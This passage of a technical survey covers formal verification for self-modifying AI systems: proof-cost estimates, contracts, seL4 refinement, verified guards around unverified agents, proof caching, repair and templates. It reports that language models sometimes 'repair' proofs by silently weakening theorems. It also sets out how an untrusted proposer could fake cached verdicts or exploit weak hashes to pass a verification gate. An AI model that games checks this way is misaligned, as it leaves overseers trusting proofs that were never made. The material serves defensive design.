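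Both agents eventually found all 2,187 targets, so the counterexamples made the search faster without enlarging what the verifier could accept. Lu shows the difference by restricting which gates the agent may edit. In one example, the agent can change only the four gates next to the inputs, and the other three remain AND. The target program outputs 1 if the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1. When the first four inputs are 1 and the last four are 0, the second half of the tree outputs 0, because AND, OR and XOR all turn two zeros into zero. The AND gate at the top therefore outputs 0, but the target outputs 1. Feedback can't make this target reachable; only permission to edit the top gate can. A fixed verifier whose definitions omit a processor instruction has the same limitation.

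The reduction from 1,094 to 10.42 covers only calls to the verifier. The second agent still compared the skipped candidates with its stored counterexamples, so its total computation did not fall by the same factor. These comparisons hardly matter when each takes a fraction of a second and a proof takes hours. Lu's verifier also always gives a definite answer because it tests all 256 inputs. For real software, a search for counterexamples may find nothing even though the candidate is wrong, and the prover then still has to work on that candidate.

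### A formula for the cost of a change

The mean cost of a change is approximately

(1 − t) · n · (1 − c) · k.

Here t is the share of changes that fit a proof template, which is a theorem that covers a family of changes. Each remaining change has n proof obligations. The system can answer a share c of these from a cache of earlier proofs, and k is the mean effort each new proof takes. The formula ignores the effort of template checks and cache lookups.

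Suppose each change outside the templates creates 200 obligations. This number and the values of t and c are illustrative. For k, we can use the mean times from two of the experiments above, 321 seconds for Kan and colleagues' agent and 139 minutes for He and colleagues' system. They proved different theorems on different hardware, so the two columns below give a range of times, not a comparison of the systems.

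| Templates (t) | Cache (c) | Cost if k = 321 seconds | Cost if k = 139 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17.8 hours | 19.3 days |
| 0.5 | 0 | 8.9 hours | 9.7 days |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 hours | 1.9 days |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 54 minutes | 23 hours |

The Darwin Gödel Machine proposed a change about every 4.2 hours. Without templates or a cache, a single prover would fall behind at either speed. With both templates and a cache, the faster prover would keep up easily, but the slower one would still need more than five times the available time.

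These figures measure work, and running several provers in parallel would shorten the wait. But a change can't be accepted until its slowest proof is finished. The longest proof in the Iris experiment took 4.7 hours, so even 200 provers working at once could miss a 4.2-hour deadline. Failed candidates also add work. If half of all candidates were unprovable, and the prover spent as long on them as on the provable ones, each accepted change would take twice as much work.

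In this formula, c and k are not independent, because a cache mostly answers routine obligations that recur in every version, and these are usually quick to prove. Suppose the 90 percent that the cache answers would have taken a minute each, while the mean over all 200 obligations is still 321 seconds. The remaining 10 percent must then average 2,670 seconds, because 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 2,670 = 321. With half of all changes covered by templates, the mean time per change is 7.4 hours instead of 54 minutes, and the faster prover falls behind too.

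## Hierarchical verification: dividing one proof into many

Hierarchical verification means splitting a system into components and proving each one separately, so a change to one routine should not require a new proof about the whole system. This lowers the number of proof obligations per change, n in the cost formula. Engineers can split the system into parts that exchange data, or into layers of specification, design and code. They can also put a small verified component in front of a large unverified one, so that most of the system needs no proof.

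### Contracts

A contract specifies what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) uses the notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for the claim that any system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also has the property P. The simplest rule for two components is

if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

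Here ∥ means that the components run together, and "true" means that nothing is assumed. If M₂ guarantees A without any assumption, and M₁ guarantees P whenever A holds, then M₁ and M₂ running together guarantee P.

Version `v1` of the budget controller, which never pays more than half of the remaining money b, can be split this way. M₂ computes an allowance a, here b/2, and M₁ pays the smaller of the request and the allowance. A is the statement that a ≤ b, and P is the statement that the payment is at most b. If the system later changes the allowance to b/3, it only needs to prove that b/3 ≤ b. If it rewrites M₁ instead, it must prove again that the payment is at most b, but it can assume a ≤ b and ignore how M₂ works.

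Contracts also split the search for invariants by component. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), if an invariant I₁ justifies the first component's contract and I₂ justifies the second's, then their conjunction, I₁ ∧ I₂, justifies the pair's contract. Splitting the search could help on the Vero benchmark, where agents failed whole groups of specifications because they missed a few invariants.

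### When components rely on each other

Assumptions can be circular. Suppose a ledger reports the remaining money to a payer, which stays within the budget only if the ledger is right. The ledger subtracts payments using Lean's natural numbers, which never go below 0, so it is right only if the payer never overspends. Can we conclude that both work?

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows that whether two processes can safely rely on each other's guarantees depends on the kind of guarantee. In its example, one process repeatedly sets c to the value of d, another repeatedly sets d to the value of c, and both variables start at 0. Each process guarantees that the variable it sets is always 0 if the other variable is always 0, and both variables do stay at 0. Each process also guarantees that its variable eventually equals 1 if the other variable eventually equals 1, but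 neither variable ever becomes 1. This is the procrastination paradox with two processes instead of an endless series of versions.

The guarantee "always 0" is a safety property, meaning it can fail only at a particular moment. One process would have to break its guarantee first, while the other's still held, and its contract rules that out. "Eventually 1" is not a safety property because it has no such moment.

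Abadi and Plotkin, in *A Logical View of Composition*, give a formal rule for this case. Let Eᵢ be the assumption of component i, Mᵢ its guarantee, and E an assumption about the outside world. Let Eᵢ → Mᵢ mean that Mᵢ holds at least as long as Eᵢ does, and let ⊢ mean "implies". Then

if E ∧ M₁ ∧ … ∧ Mₙ ⊢ E₁ ∧ … ∧ Eₙ,

then (E₁ → M₁) ∧ … ∧ (Eₙ → Mₙ) ⊢ E → (M₁ ∧ … ∧ Mₙ).

The side condition is that all of these are safety properties, that only a step by component i can break Mᵢ, and that no step by component i can break Eᵢ.

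The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Suppose every guarantee has held so far and component i takes the next step. That step cannot break any other component's guarantee. Eᵢ held before the step, by the rule's premise, and component i cannot break it, so Eᵢ still holds afterward. By the contract, Mᵢ holds too.

Without the side condition, the rule would let us prove any statement M. If M₁ and M₂ were both M, each contract would be M → M, which is always true, and M would follow by the rule.

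The payer and the ledger satisfy the side condition if the payer's guarantee covers each payment it makes and the ledger's covers each balance it reports. Both guarantees then hold, even though each depends on the other.

In Abadi and Lamport's contracts, if the environment satisfies the assumption through step n, the component must satisfy its guarantee through step n + 1. Deadlines therefore help the proposer find the fault, because it appears in the proof about one component. For example, "c equals 1 by step 10" is a safety property, but the first process cannot guarantee it, because c can still be 0 at step 10 if d was 0 through step 9.

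Splitting a proof is not always worthwhile. Abadi and Lamport note that it helps only if each component works under a simple assumption about the others, and as of 1995 they had applied their composition theorem only to toy examples. Lamport later subtitled *Composition*, a paper on this kind of reasoning, "A Way to Make Proofs Harder". Splitting may well make a single proof about a finished system harder, since someone also has to find and prove the contracts. The extra work is easier to justify for a self-modifying system, because the same contracts can be reused at every later change.

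### Specification, design and code

A program refines a specification if the specification allows everything the program can do. If the code refines a design and the design refines an abstract specification, the code refines the abstract specification. The usual proof method, forward simulation, relates program states to specification states. If a program state s corresponds to a specification state σ, and the program can move from s to s′, the specification must be able to move from σ to some σ′ that corresponds to s′.

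The seL4 operating-system kernel has an abstract specification, an executable specification that serves as the design, C code and compiled machine code. According to Klein et al. (2014), proving that the design refines the abstract specification took about eight person-years, including the invariants, and proving that the C code refines the design took about three. A change confined to the C code leaves the eight-person-year proof intact.

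One optimisation shows how this works in practice. The developers added a "fastpath", 287 lines of hand-tuned C that handle the most common kind of message between programs. It cut the time for one system call from 1,522 processor cycles to 220. They verified it in two stages:

1. They wrote an executable specification of the fastpath and proved that the new C code implements it.
2. They proved that this specification refines the existing executable specification of the whole kernel.

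The existing proof then connected the result to the abstract specification. The second stage was difficult because the fastpath performs several checks and updates in a different order, and the developers had to prove that the reordering makes no difference. Reusing the upper layer saved a great deal of work, but verifying the 287 lines of code still took one experienced engineer about five months and 5,913 lines of proof.

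Changing the compiler affects only the bottom layer. Klein et al. built a tool that compares each compiled function with the meaning of its C source. At a moderate optimisation level, it succeeded for every function in the original verification except some hardware routines that the proof already assumed to be correct. At a higher level, it succeeded for 79 percent of functions. A new compiler setting can therefore leave the system without its proof about the machine code, while the proofs about the C code still hold.

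Changes near the top of the hierarchy can affect everything below. The number of changed lines is a poor guide to the amount of new proof needed. When the seL4 team added a system call that combined existing ones, updating the proof took less than a week. Adding reply capabilities changed less than 5 percent of the code, but re-verification took a person-year because the change broke invariants on which many other proofs relied.

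Verified compilers such as CakeML's are also layered. Each pass translates the program into a slightly lower-level language and has its own proof that it preserves the program's meaning. Improving one pass requires a new proof only for that pass, as long as its source and target languages do not change.

### Guards around unverified components

A guard is a small verified component that checks or limits what a large unverified one does. The cap on the budget controller's payments is an example.

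Engineers who build aircraft and robots use a related design called the Simplex architecture. An unverified controller, perhaps a neural network, normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple backup controller when the machine is about to violate a safety limit. In Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed roll and pull-up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The backup need not perform as well as the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this design as separating capability from authority, since the learned controller proposes actions but may carry them out only while the monitor permits.

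Even the backup controller doesn't need its own proof. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced that proof with checks at run time and proved that the whole system is still safe, so both controllers could change without a new proof. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, the architecture prevented collisions although the neural-network controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

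Several projects from 2026 put guards around AI agents. In *Containment Verification* (2026), the guarantee depends on a verified policy at the boundary between the agent and the outside world, and on every external action passing through that boundary. The model, its prompts and its training can therefore change without affecting the guarantee.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, require a proof for every action instead of every change. Their agent runs inside an isolated program called the Airlock, and each of its tool calls must come with a Lean proof. Let C be the condition that the contract protects, v what the agent can see, and D a model of what the tool may do. To make a call with input i, the agent must prove that

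∀s. (View(s) = v ∧ C(s)) → ∀s′. (D(i, s, s′) → C(s′)).

In words, if the current state s satisfies C and matches what the agent sees, then every state s′ that the call might produce, even temporarily, also satisfies C. The Airlock writes this statement itself. It also requires a proof that the model allows at least one outcome, because otherwise a call outside the model would satisfy the statement trivially.

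In their example, a travel agent may commit at most 2,000 euros and may book only hotels that an agreed AI model rates at least 7 out of 10. The agent can book a hotel for 900 euros by proving that the total stays within the limit. It cannot book a hotel that pays it a commission but has a rating of 5. The contract does not limit individual payments, so the agent may divide the budget in any way.

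Ciliberto and colleagues proved that C holds at every instant, even if the agent is malicious, under four assumptions:

- The proof checker is sound.
- The models cover everything that the tools and outside events can do.
- The Airlock's own control routine starts the contract in a state that satisfies C and preserves C.
- The Airlock runs as specified.

None of these is about the agent itself, so a new version needs no proof before it starts. But each version must keep producing proofs for as long as it acts. This tradeoff is worthwhile when the proofs are simple arithmetic, but not when an action is urgent and its proof is hard to find.

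*Agenra* (2026) does not require a proof for each action. Before a tool runs, Lean functions check the call against a set of rules and deduct it from a quota. The developers proved properties of these functions beforehand. The rules must be ones that a program can decide during the call, whereas the Airlock can enforce any precise condition for which the agent can find proofs.

### Counting obligations for the budget controller

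Suppose the budget controller has grown to ten components, one of which caps the final payment, and each component has 20 proof obligations. The system changes each component ten times and cannot reuse old proofs of any obligation a change affects.

| Arrangement | Obligations over 100 changes |
|---|---|
| One undivided proof | 20,000 |
| A contract for each component | 2,000 |
| The same, but 5 changes alter a contract on which all ten components rely | 2,900 |
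| A verified cap around nine unverified components | 200 |

With an undivided proof, every change requires proving all 200 obligations again. Contracts reduce this to 20. If five changes affect every component, those five account for 1,000 of the 2,900 obligations, or about a third.

With the cap as a guard, only the ten changes to the cap need proofs. In the toy language, the cap may never need to change. The saving is large because the system proves much less. The cap guarantees only that the controller never overspends, whereas the contracts could also guarantee, for instance, that it never ignores an urgent request.

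### Lemmas inside a proof

A single proof can have a hierarchy too. A lemma is an intermediate statement that is proved once and then used wherever it is needed. Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut, and cut elimination removes lemmas by copying their proofs everywhere they are used.

*Don't Eliminate Cut* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026) gives a small Lean example in which seven steps lead from A to B and the goal is "(B and B) and (B and B)". The seven steps appear once if B is proved as a lemma and four times if it isn't. If the goal doubles in this way ten times instead of twice, a proof without lemmas contains 1,024 copies of those steps, or 7,168 steps, while a proof with lemmas needs 17, the original seven plus one for each doubling.

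The logician George Boolos had already shown in 1984 that removing lemmas can make a short proof astronomically long. Sonoda and colleagues ask how this affects a program that learns to prove theorems from examples. Suppose lemmas build on one another to a depth of D, and that a proof takes about λᴰ decisions with lemmas and Λᴰ without them, where Λ is much larger than λ. Their main theorem gives the ratio between the amounts of training data for the two methods as at least roughly

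(Λ/λ)^(D/(pγ)).

p reflects how clearly the right steps stand out from the alternatives, and γ reflects how quickly the program's errors fall as it gets more data. With λ = 2, Λ = 4, D = 5 and both p and γ equal to ½, the proof takes about 32 decisions with lemmas and 1,024 without them. The program without lemmas then needs about a million times as much data.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that the number of decisions grows exponentially, so it covers only problems whose proofs reuse lemmas heavily. It also assumes that near-ties between good and bad steps are rare, that the search tries every step on its list of likely candidates, and that the program can infer the lemma structure from its examples. The formula compares amounts of data that are sufficient for success, so it does not rule out that a program without lemmas could succeed with less.

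Sonoda and colleagues cite three recent Lean provers that use this kind of structure. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 breaks goals into subgoals recursively, Seed-Prover reuses lemmas it has already proved, and Aristotle drafts lemmas informally to guide its formal search. But more structure does not always help, as Yao found with the tree of partial proofs.

The choice of lemmas matters most. *LeanMarathon* (2026) assigns it to one agent, which writes a skeleton of lemmas with the proofs left blank. Workers then fill in the proofs, and each may edit only its own lemma and a small region around it. A poor skeleton leads to a large "repair radius", meaning that fixing one fault requires changing many lemmas. A separate agent checks that the main theorem has the intended meaning, since the workers could otherwise produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

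### Where the division breaks down

Contracts save the most work when the boundaries between components stay in place, but a system that redesigns itself may need to move them. Merging two components or passing new information between them changes the contracts, and every component that relied on the old ones needs a new proof. A gate that required a great deal of proof work for such changes would push the system toward small local improvements, even when a redesign would be better.

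Some properties depend on several components together, such as a requirement that ten components finish within 100 milliseconds in total. The designers could limit each component to 10 milliseconds, but the gate would then reject a redesign in which one takes 15 and another takes 2, even though the total falls. The limits may also be hard to prove, because components that share a memory cache can slow one another down.

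Total spending raises a similar problem if two components can pay at the same time. Each may read a balance of 100 and pay 60, which is safe on its own, but together they spend 120. Abadi and Lamport had the same problem when they joined two queues into a longer one, and had to assume that different components never change their outputs simultaneously. For spending, a guard that handles all payments one at a time solves the problem.

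To prove confidentiality for seL4, Klein et al. had to add details about virtual memory to the model at every layer. The original proof allowed user programs to change any memory that users could access. This was enough to show that the kernel itself worked correctly, but too weak to show that one user's data could not influence what another user sees.

A guard also protects only what its specification mentions. The cap would let a neural network spend the entire budget on one fraudulent request. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing a contract cannot correct wrong terms, and their hotel rule is only as reliable as the AI model that rates the hotels. Such gaps become more dangerous as the unverified component improves, because a more capable system is better at finding harmful actions that the guard permits. No proof obligation slows that improvement.

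## Proof caching and repair: reusing work after a change

Contracts limit how far a change can spread, but they save work only if the system can identify which old proofs still hold. A proof cache does this by storing each result under a key, a short fingerprint of everything the result depends on. Before proving an obligation, the system computes its key and searches the cache for a match. A match means the system has already proved exactly this obligation. If there is no match, it may still be able to adapt an old proof, which is called proof repair.

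### What a key has to cover

The key must cover the statement, every definition behind it, the permitted axioms and the version of the proof checker. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, give a formula for most of this. Their tool stores people's reviews of Lean statements rather than proofs, but a changed definition can make either out of date. For a definition or theorem d, the fingerprint is

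R(d) = H(F(d), {(u, R(u)) : u ∈ D(d)}).

H is a cryptographic hash function, and F(d) is a fingerprint of d alone. For a theorem, F(d) covers the statement but not the proof. D(d) is the set of items in the project that the statement or definition mentions. Because the formula also applies to each u, changing a basic definition changes the fingerprint of everything built on it. A separate fingerprint records the versions of Lean and all outside libraries. A proof cache would add the list of permitted axioms.

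Che and colleagues compute F from the statement as Lean's kernel receives it, because a statement's meaning can change while its source text stays the same. In Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, an edit to a line above a definition changed the definition's meaning to the kernel but not its text, and 26 theorems mentioned that definition in their statements. In a test on 229 pairs of successive Mathlib revisions, the tool sent 118 of 12,898 simulated reviews back to the reviewer. Every text-based method either missed at least 38 of those 118 or sent back at least 13 times as many reviews as the tool did.

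### Two edits to the budget controller

The Lean code for the budget controller contains four theorems, whose statements depend on these definitions:

| Theorem | Definitions behind the statement |
|---|---|
| `v0_safe` | `Prog`, `spend`, `Safe`, `v0` |
| `v1_accepted` | `Prog`, `spend`, `Safe`, `Gate`, `v0`, `v1` |
| `request_rejected` | `Prog`, `spend`, `Safe`, `Gate`, `v0` |
| `chain_safe` | `Prog`, `spend`, `Safe`, `Gate`, `Reached` |

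Suppose the system changes `v1` to pay at most a quarter of the remaining money instead of half. Only the key of `v1_accepted` changes, so the results for the other three come from the cache.

Suppose instead that someone changes `spend` so that `half` rounds up. All four cache keys change, so no lookup succeeds. But the system can rerun the old proofs before looking for new ones, and three still pass because they don't involve halving. The proof of `v1_accepted` fails because its `show` line states the goal with `b / 2`. Replacing this with `(b + 1) / 2` repairs the proof.

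Both edits therefore require one new line of proof, although they invalidate different numbers of keys. A changed key means only that the system must recheck the old proof.

The proof of `request_rejected` also uses `v0_safe`, but only its statement. If someone finds a shorter proof of `v0_safe`, nothing else needs checking.

### How much existing systems save

Lean's ordinary build works with whole files. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard et al., 2025) explains that Lean can compile a file only after fully checking every file it imports, so the arrangement of imports affects how much Lean must recompile after an edit. Mathlib had 1.9 million lines by then, and its users normally download compiled files from a shared cache instead of building them.

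Tracking individual proofs is more precise. In 2017, Celik, Palmskog and Gligoric introduced iCoq, a tool for regression proof selection. It finds the definitions and lemmas a revision has changed, follows their dependencies and checks only the affected proofs. Over 24 revisions of Verdi, a Coq project of more than 50,000 lines for verifying distributed systems, iCoq checked 4,458 proofs instead of 65,413, and the total time fell from about nine hours to 56 minutes.

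This average is too optimistic for a self-modifying system. Sixteen of the 24 revisions affected no proofs, whereas nearly every self-modification would change code that some proof describes. For one Verdi revision that affected 63 percent of the proofs, iCoq reduced checking time only from 1,360 to 1,178 seconds.

A successor, *piCoq* (Palmskog, Celik and Gligoric, 2018), also checks several proofs at once. With four processes, it was 28.6 times faster on Verdi than checking everything in sequence, but only about twice as fast on Fomegac, a small project.

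A cache can also reuse parts of a proof. Dafny divides each procedure into many small checks and sends them to an automatic solver. *Fine-Grained Caching of Verification Results* (Leino and Wüstholz, 2015) describes a cache that first skips every procedure whose code and dependencies have not changed. This alone made verification more than ten times faster in many of the eight recorded programming sessions.

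They then reused results inside changed procedures, which saved a further 17 percent on average. For example, if a procedure that guaranteed a result r ≥ 0 now guarantees r ≥ 1, the verifier marks each later check in the calling code as "already proved if r ≥ 0", and the solver can immediately confirm that the condition holds. Strengthening a component's guarantee therefore adds almost no work when its callers are verified again. In one session, a change to a widely used function affected 11 procedures. The finer cache settled 400 of their 971 checks and cut the time from 28 to 14 seconds.

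### Proof localisation

When reuse requires an exact match, even a small, irrelevant edit can make a solver repeat its whole search. Solvers are slow mainly because they try thousands of general facts, called axioms, in many combinations. Gopinathan, Spiliopoulos and colleagues (2025) present a tool called Axolocl in *Accelerating Automated Program Verifiers by Automatic Proof Localization*. After a successful run, Axolocl records which axioms each proof needed and rewrites the program so that the solver considers only those next time.

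The first attempt failed because proofs also depended on logically irrelevant axioms. For example, one axiom states that joining two lists gives a non-empty list if either one is non-empty. If the solver is set to try this axiom only after it has encountered the lengths of both lists, a different axiom, about length, has to introduce those lengths first, although the finished proof doesn't need it. Gopinathan and colleagues call such unneeded axioms "lurking axioms" and find them by tracing what led the solver to each useful step.

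Localisation made verification 100 to 1,000 times faster for some files that had taken over a minute, and it slowed none of the files in that group. Across whole projects, the speedup ranged from none to a factor of 4.3. One file that had taken about 35 seconds took four times as long. The large gains on slow files mostly remained when Gopinathan and colleagues renamed symbols and reordered assertions at random, which is encouraging for programs that keep changing. But localisation needs an initial proof, so it doesn't help with an obligation that nobody has proved before.

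### Repairing a proof that no longer fits

Suppose a library represents numbers in unary, so that 3 is the successor of the successor of the successor of zero, and its developers want to switch to faster binary numbers. They could convert every binary number back to unary before using an old theorem, but the library would still depend on the old representation. *Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences* (Plante, Paul and colleagues, 2026) explains the theory behind tools that instead translate the old proofs to the new representation.

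Such a tool needs a configuration, which matches the building blocks of the old type with counterparts in the new one:

1. Unary zero corresponds to binary zero.
2. The unary successor corresponds to a function that adds 1 to a binary number. Binary numbers have no successor among their basic constructors, so someone has to write this function.
3. Induction on unary numbers corresponds to a proved principle of induction on binary numbers that uses the same two cases.
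4. The rules for calculating with the old pieces correspond to theorems about the new ones.

The old proof that n + 0 = n has a case for zero and a case that goes from n to n + 1. The tool keeps this structure and replaces each unary piece with its binary counterpart. The resulting proof is about binary numbers and contains no references to unary ones.

Plante and colleagues prove that, once the old type has these pieces, a configuration contains the same information as an exact two-way correspondence between the types. They also show that the method does not need univalence, an axiom about equivalent types that conflicts with Lean's logic, so developers could build such tools for Lean. The restriction to exact correspondences is severe for a self-modifying system, because the method suits a change of data format but not a new version that behaves differently.

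### Repair by language models

Language models can attempt any kind of repair, but they may not succeed. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) describes a collection of broken Lean proofs, each with its error message and a corrected version. After training on the collection, the small proving model Goedel-Prover-V2-8B repaired 34.6 percent of test proofs, up from 15.5 percent. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, improved from 1.1 to 27.4 percent.

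These rates are weak evidence of how well repair works after a real change. The researchers made the broken proofs by inserting errors into correct ones, so a fix always existed close by. A change to a program can make the theorem itself false, in which case its proof cannot be repaired.

Restricting what a model may edit makes repair cheaper. *BlueprintRepair* (Khrulev, 2026) compared three ways for a model to edit a proof organised as a graph of lemmas: choosing from ten small operations on named lemmas, patching the source text, or rewriting the whole file. The test set was 142 deliberately created failures. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all three methods solved almost the same number of localised failures, but for each success, patching cost 1.3 times as much as the small operations and rewriting cost about twice as much.

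The small operations also cannot alter the main theorem, which matters because models sometimes "repair" a proof by changing what it proves. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) reports that silent changes to statements were the most worrying behaviour its developers observed. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) warns that a project can still compile after a repair tool has weakened a theorem or added a convenient assumption. The proof gate would reject such a substitute, but a weakened lemma inside the project can still waste effort, because other proofs may need the original.

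### Libraries of learned lemmas

A system can also store lemmas that might help with future obligations, much as the Gödel machine freezes successful proof techniques. LEGO-Prover, which translates informal proofs into Isabelle, uses a language model to build such a library. *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, which Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues presented at EACL in March 2026, tests whether LEGO-Prover reuses what it stores.

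Llama 3.1 almost never reused a library lemma across proofs. Its successful attempts had 721 different lemmas available, of which 231 appeared by name in a finished proof and only three appeared in more than one. Many lemmas were too specialised to reuse, such as an exact formula for the product of 2^(2^k) + 3^(2^k) over all k below n. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also looked for lemmas that the model had copied with small changes, and found no evidence that it reused those either.

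LEGO-Prover had seemed successful because it used far more computation than the method it was compared with. With o3-mini, it solved 27.8 percent of a set of competition problems, against 19.4 percent for a simpler method without a library, but it used 13 times as much computation. When both used about the same amount, LEGO-Prover solved only 15.3 percent. With Llama 3.1, however, it still solved more problems than the simpler method at equal computation, 15.7 percent against 8.2 percent.

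This is strong evidence against assuming that a stored lemma will be useful, but competition problems have little in common. Successive versions of one program share most of their definitions, so their proofs are more likely to need the same lemmas, as specifications within a single Vero project often did. The designers of a self-modifying system should still count how often it reuses each lemma, and compare the library's results with those from using the same computation for more proof attempts.

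### How a cache can become unsafe

A cache key that omits a dependency can make a false statement look proved. Suppose the key of `v0_safe` covered `Safe` and `v0` but not `spend`, and a change made `budget` return one unit more than the money left. If no money were left and the request were for 1, `v0` would pay 1, but the cache would still report `v0` as safe.

Real tools have similar gaps. Celik and colleagues note that iCoq does not track changes to custom tactics, so it may skip a proof script that no longer works. This is fairly harmless because the theorem remains true if its statement and definitions are unchanged. A more serious gap is that iCoq relies on a Coq mode that ignores universe constraints, the rules that stop a type from containing itself and so causing a contradiction. Coq can check these constraints only for a whole project at once.

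iCoq also computes its fingerprints with MD5, a hash function for which attackers can deliberately construct two inputs with the same result. This is unlikely to matter among honest developers, but a gate that faces an untrusted proposer needs a stronger function.

A cache of verdicts, like the one in Dafny, requires trust in whatever wrote them. If the proposer can write to the cache, it can record "proved" for something that was never proved, even if the cache keys are perfect. Storing the proofs avoids this, because the kernel can check them again. The system could use quick verdicts while it searches for a candidate, and the gate could then run every stored proof through the kernel before installing the candidate. This gives up some of the saving in checking time but keeps the saving in proof search, which is usually much larger.

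### Changes that leave little to reuse

The share of obligations a cache can cover, c in the cost formula, varies greatly between changes. It is lowest after changes to basic definitions, as in the Verdi revision that affected 63 percent of the proofs.

Upgrading the proof assistant or its library can invalidate every key at once. According to *Lean Refactor* (2026), Mathlib's weekly releases often rename theorems and break imports, so projects that depend on it stay with one exact version. Mathlib keeps old names for several months, with a warning that gives the new one. But as *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) points out, a project that stays with an old version doesn't automatically benefit when a later release corrects an error.

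A change to the specification can make a theorem false, so that its proof can't be repaired. Suppose the budget controller's owners redefine `Safe` so that a payment may not exceed half the money left. The proof of `chain_safe` still works, because it holds for any definition of `Safe`. But `v0_safe` is now false, since `v0` can spend everything. The later version `v1` meets the new limit, but `v1_accepted` shows only that `v1` is safe if `v0` is. The owners need to prove directly that `v1` is safe, and can then start a new chain from it.

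## Template-based proofs: proving a family of changes once

A cache helps only with obligations that the system has proved before. A proof template covers changes that nobody has made yet. It is a theorem of the form

∀p. C(p) = true → Spec(change(p)).

Here p is a parameter that describes a change, change(p) is the version that results, and C is a program that checks p. Once someone has proved the theorem, each further change of the same kind requires one run of C. In the cost formula, templates raise t, the share of changes that need no new proof.

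### A spending threshold as the parameter

Suppose the owners of the budget controller want each payment to stay within the money left and never exceed 50. The controllers below differ only in a threshold, `m`.

```lean
def Limited (p : Prog) : Prop :=
  ∀ b r, spend p b r ≤ b ∧ spend p b r ≤ 50

def capped (m : Nat) : Prog :=
  .smaller (.smaller .request .budget) (.const m)

theorem capped_limited (m : Nat) (hm : m ≤ 50) :
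    Limited (capped m) := by
  intro b r
  show min (min r b) m ≤ b ∧ min (min r b) m ≤ 50
  omega
```

The program `capped m` pays the smallest of the request, the money left and `m`. The check C is the comparison `m ≤ 50`. If the system lowers its threshold from 50 to 40 and later raises it to 45, each change requires one comparison. A threshold of 60 correctly fails the check, because `capped 60` would pay 60 whenever the request and the money left were both at least 60.

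The gate should build `capped 40` itself from the number 40. If it accepted the number and the program separately, a proposer could submit a harmless threshold along with an unrelated program.

Some templates need no check at all. The cap on a neural network's payments is one, because its proof holds for every network.

### Rewrite rules

A compiler can apply a rule such as "replace n + 0 with n" in any program, so a proof of the rule covers an unlimited number of changes. Gross, Erbsen and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Verified-Compiler Development with a Verified Rewriting Engine*, built a Coq tool on this principle. They proved once that their engine preserves the meaning of every program E:

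⟦Rewrite(E)⟧ = ⟦E⟧.

To add an optimisation, a developer proves the new rule as an ordinary Coq theorem, and a single command then builds a new engine and its proof. The proofs of the other rules do not change.

In one example, a function multiplies each number in a list by its position, counting from 0, and then computes running totals. For a list of four numbers a, b, c and d, this takes four multiplications and four additions. The engine applies rules such as a · 0 = 0 and b · 1 = b, which leaves two multiplications and two additions.

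Some rules have conditions. For example, the engine can replace dividing n by m with a faster right shift of n's binary digits only if m is a power of two. It tests this by running a small function on m, so m must have a known value at compile time. The engine cannot use a rule whose condition would need a new proof each time the rule is applied.

Building three engines, with 85, 56 and 44 rules, took about five minutes in total. They generated cryptographic code 10 to 1,000 times faster than the software they replaced.

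### Code generators and macros

That software was part of Fiat Cryptography, a Coq library that generates code for arithmetic modulo large prime numbers. Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2019) proved the general algorithms correct once, along with the steps that specialise them, in *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*. A user supplies a prime and the processor's word size, and the library produces fast code with a proof of correctness.

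For each new prime, the library still has to show that no intermediate result overflows, which it does by calculating ranges. If two digits are each at most 2³¹, their sum is at most 2³², which is just too large for a 32-bit register, so the library assigns the sum 64 bits.

Erbsen and colleagues generated code for 80 primes. Separate proofs would clearly have taken more work. In an earlier project, multiplication modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19 needed 27 times as many hand-written assertions as multiplication modulo 2¹²⁷ − 1, although the algorithm was the same. Engineers on Google's BoringSSL library later generated a new variant without consulting the tool's developers, which is good evidence that people can use a template they did not write. The developers' slides, *Fiat Cryptography*, estimate that over 95 percent of browsers' HTTPS connections now run the library's code.

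A macro is a smaller kind of generator, a named pattern that expands into machine instructions. In *Coq: The World's Best Macro Assembler?*, Kennedy, Benton and colleagues (2013) wrote x86 macros as ordinary Coq functions so they could prove theorems about the code the macros generate. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, an engineer describes reading that paper about ten years ago but never trying the method, because writing the proofs by hand seemed too laborious. AI agents now write such proofs for the engineer in Lean, and the engineer reports 200 to 600 commits a day.

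The resulting project, *evm.asm*, implements the instructions of the Ethereum blockchain's virtual machine in RISC-V code. Its macro for the logical AND of two 256-bit numbers has 17 instructions. A theorem guarantees that the macro gives the right result within 17 steps for every pair of numbers and every valid memory location. To use this theorem in a proof about other code, one only has to prove that the macro's starting conditions hold. The step limits of successive macros add up, so the theorems also bound running time, which the budget controller's `spend` function cannot express.

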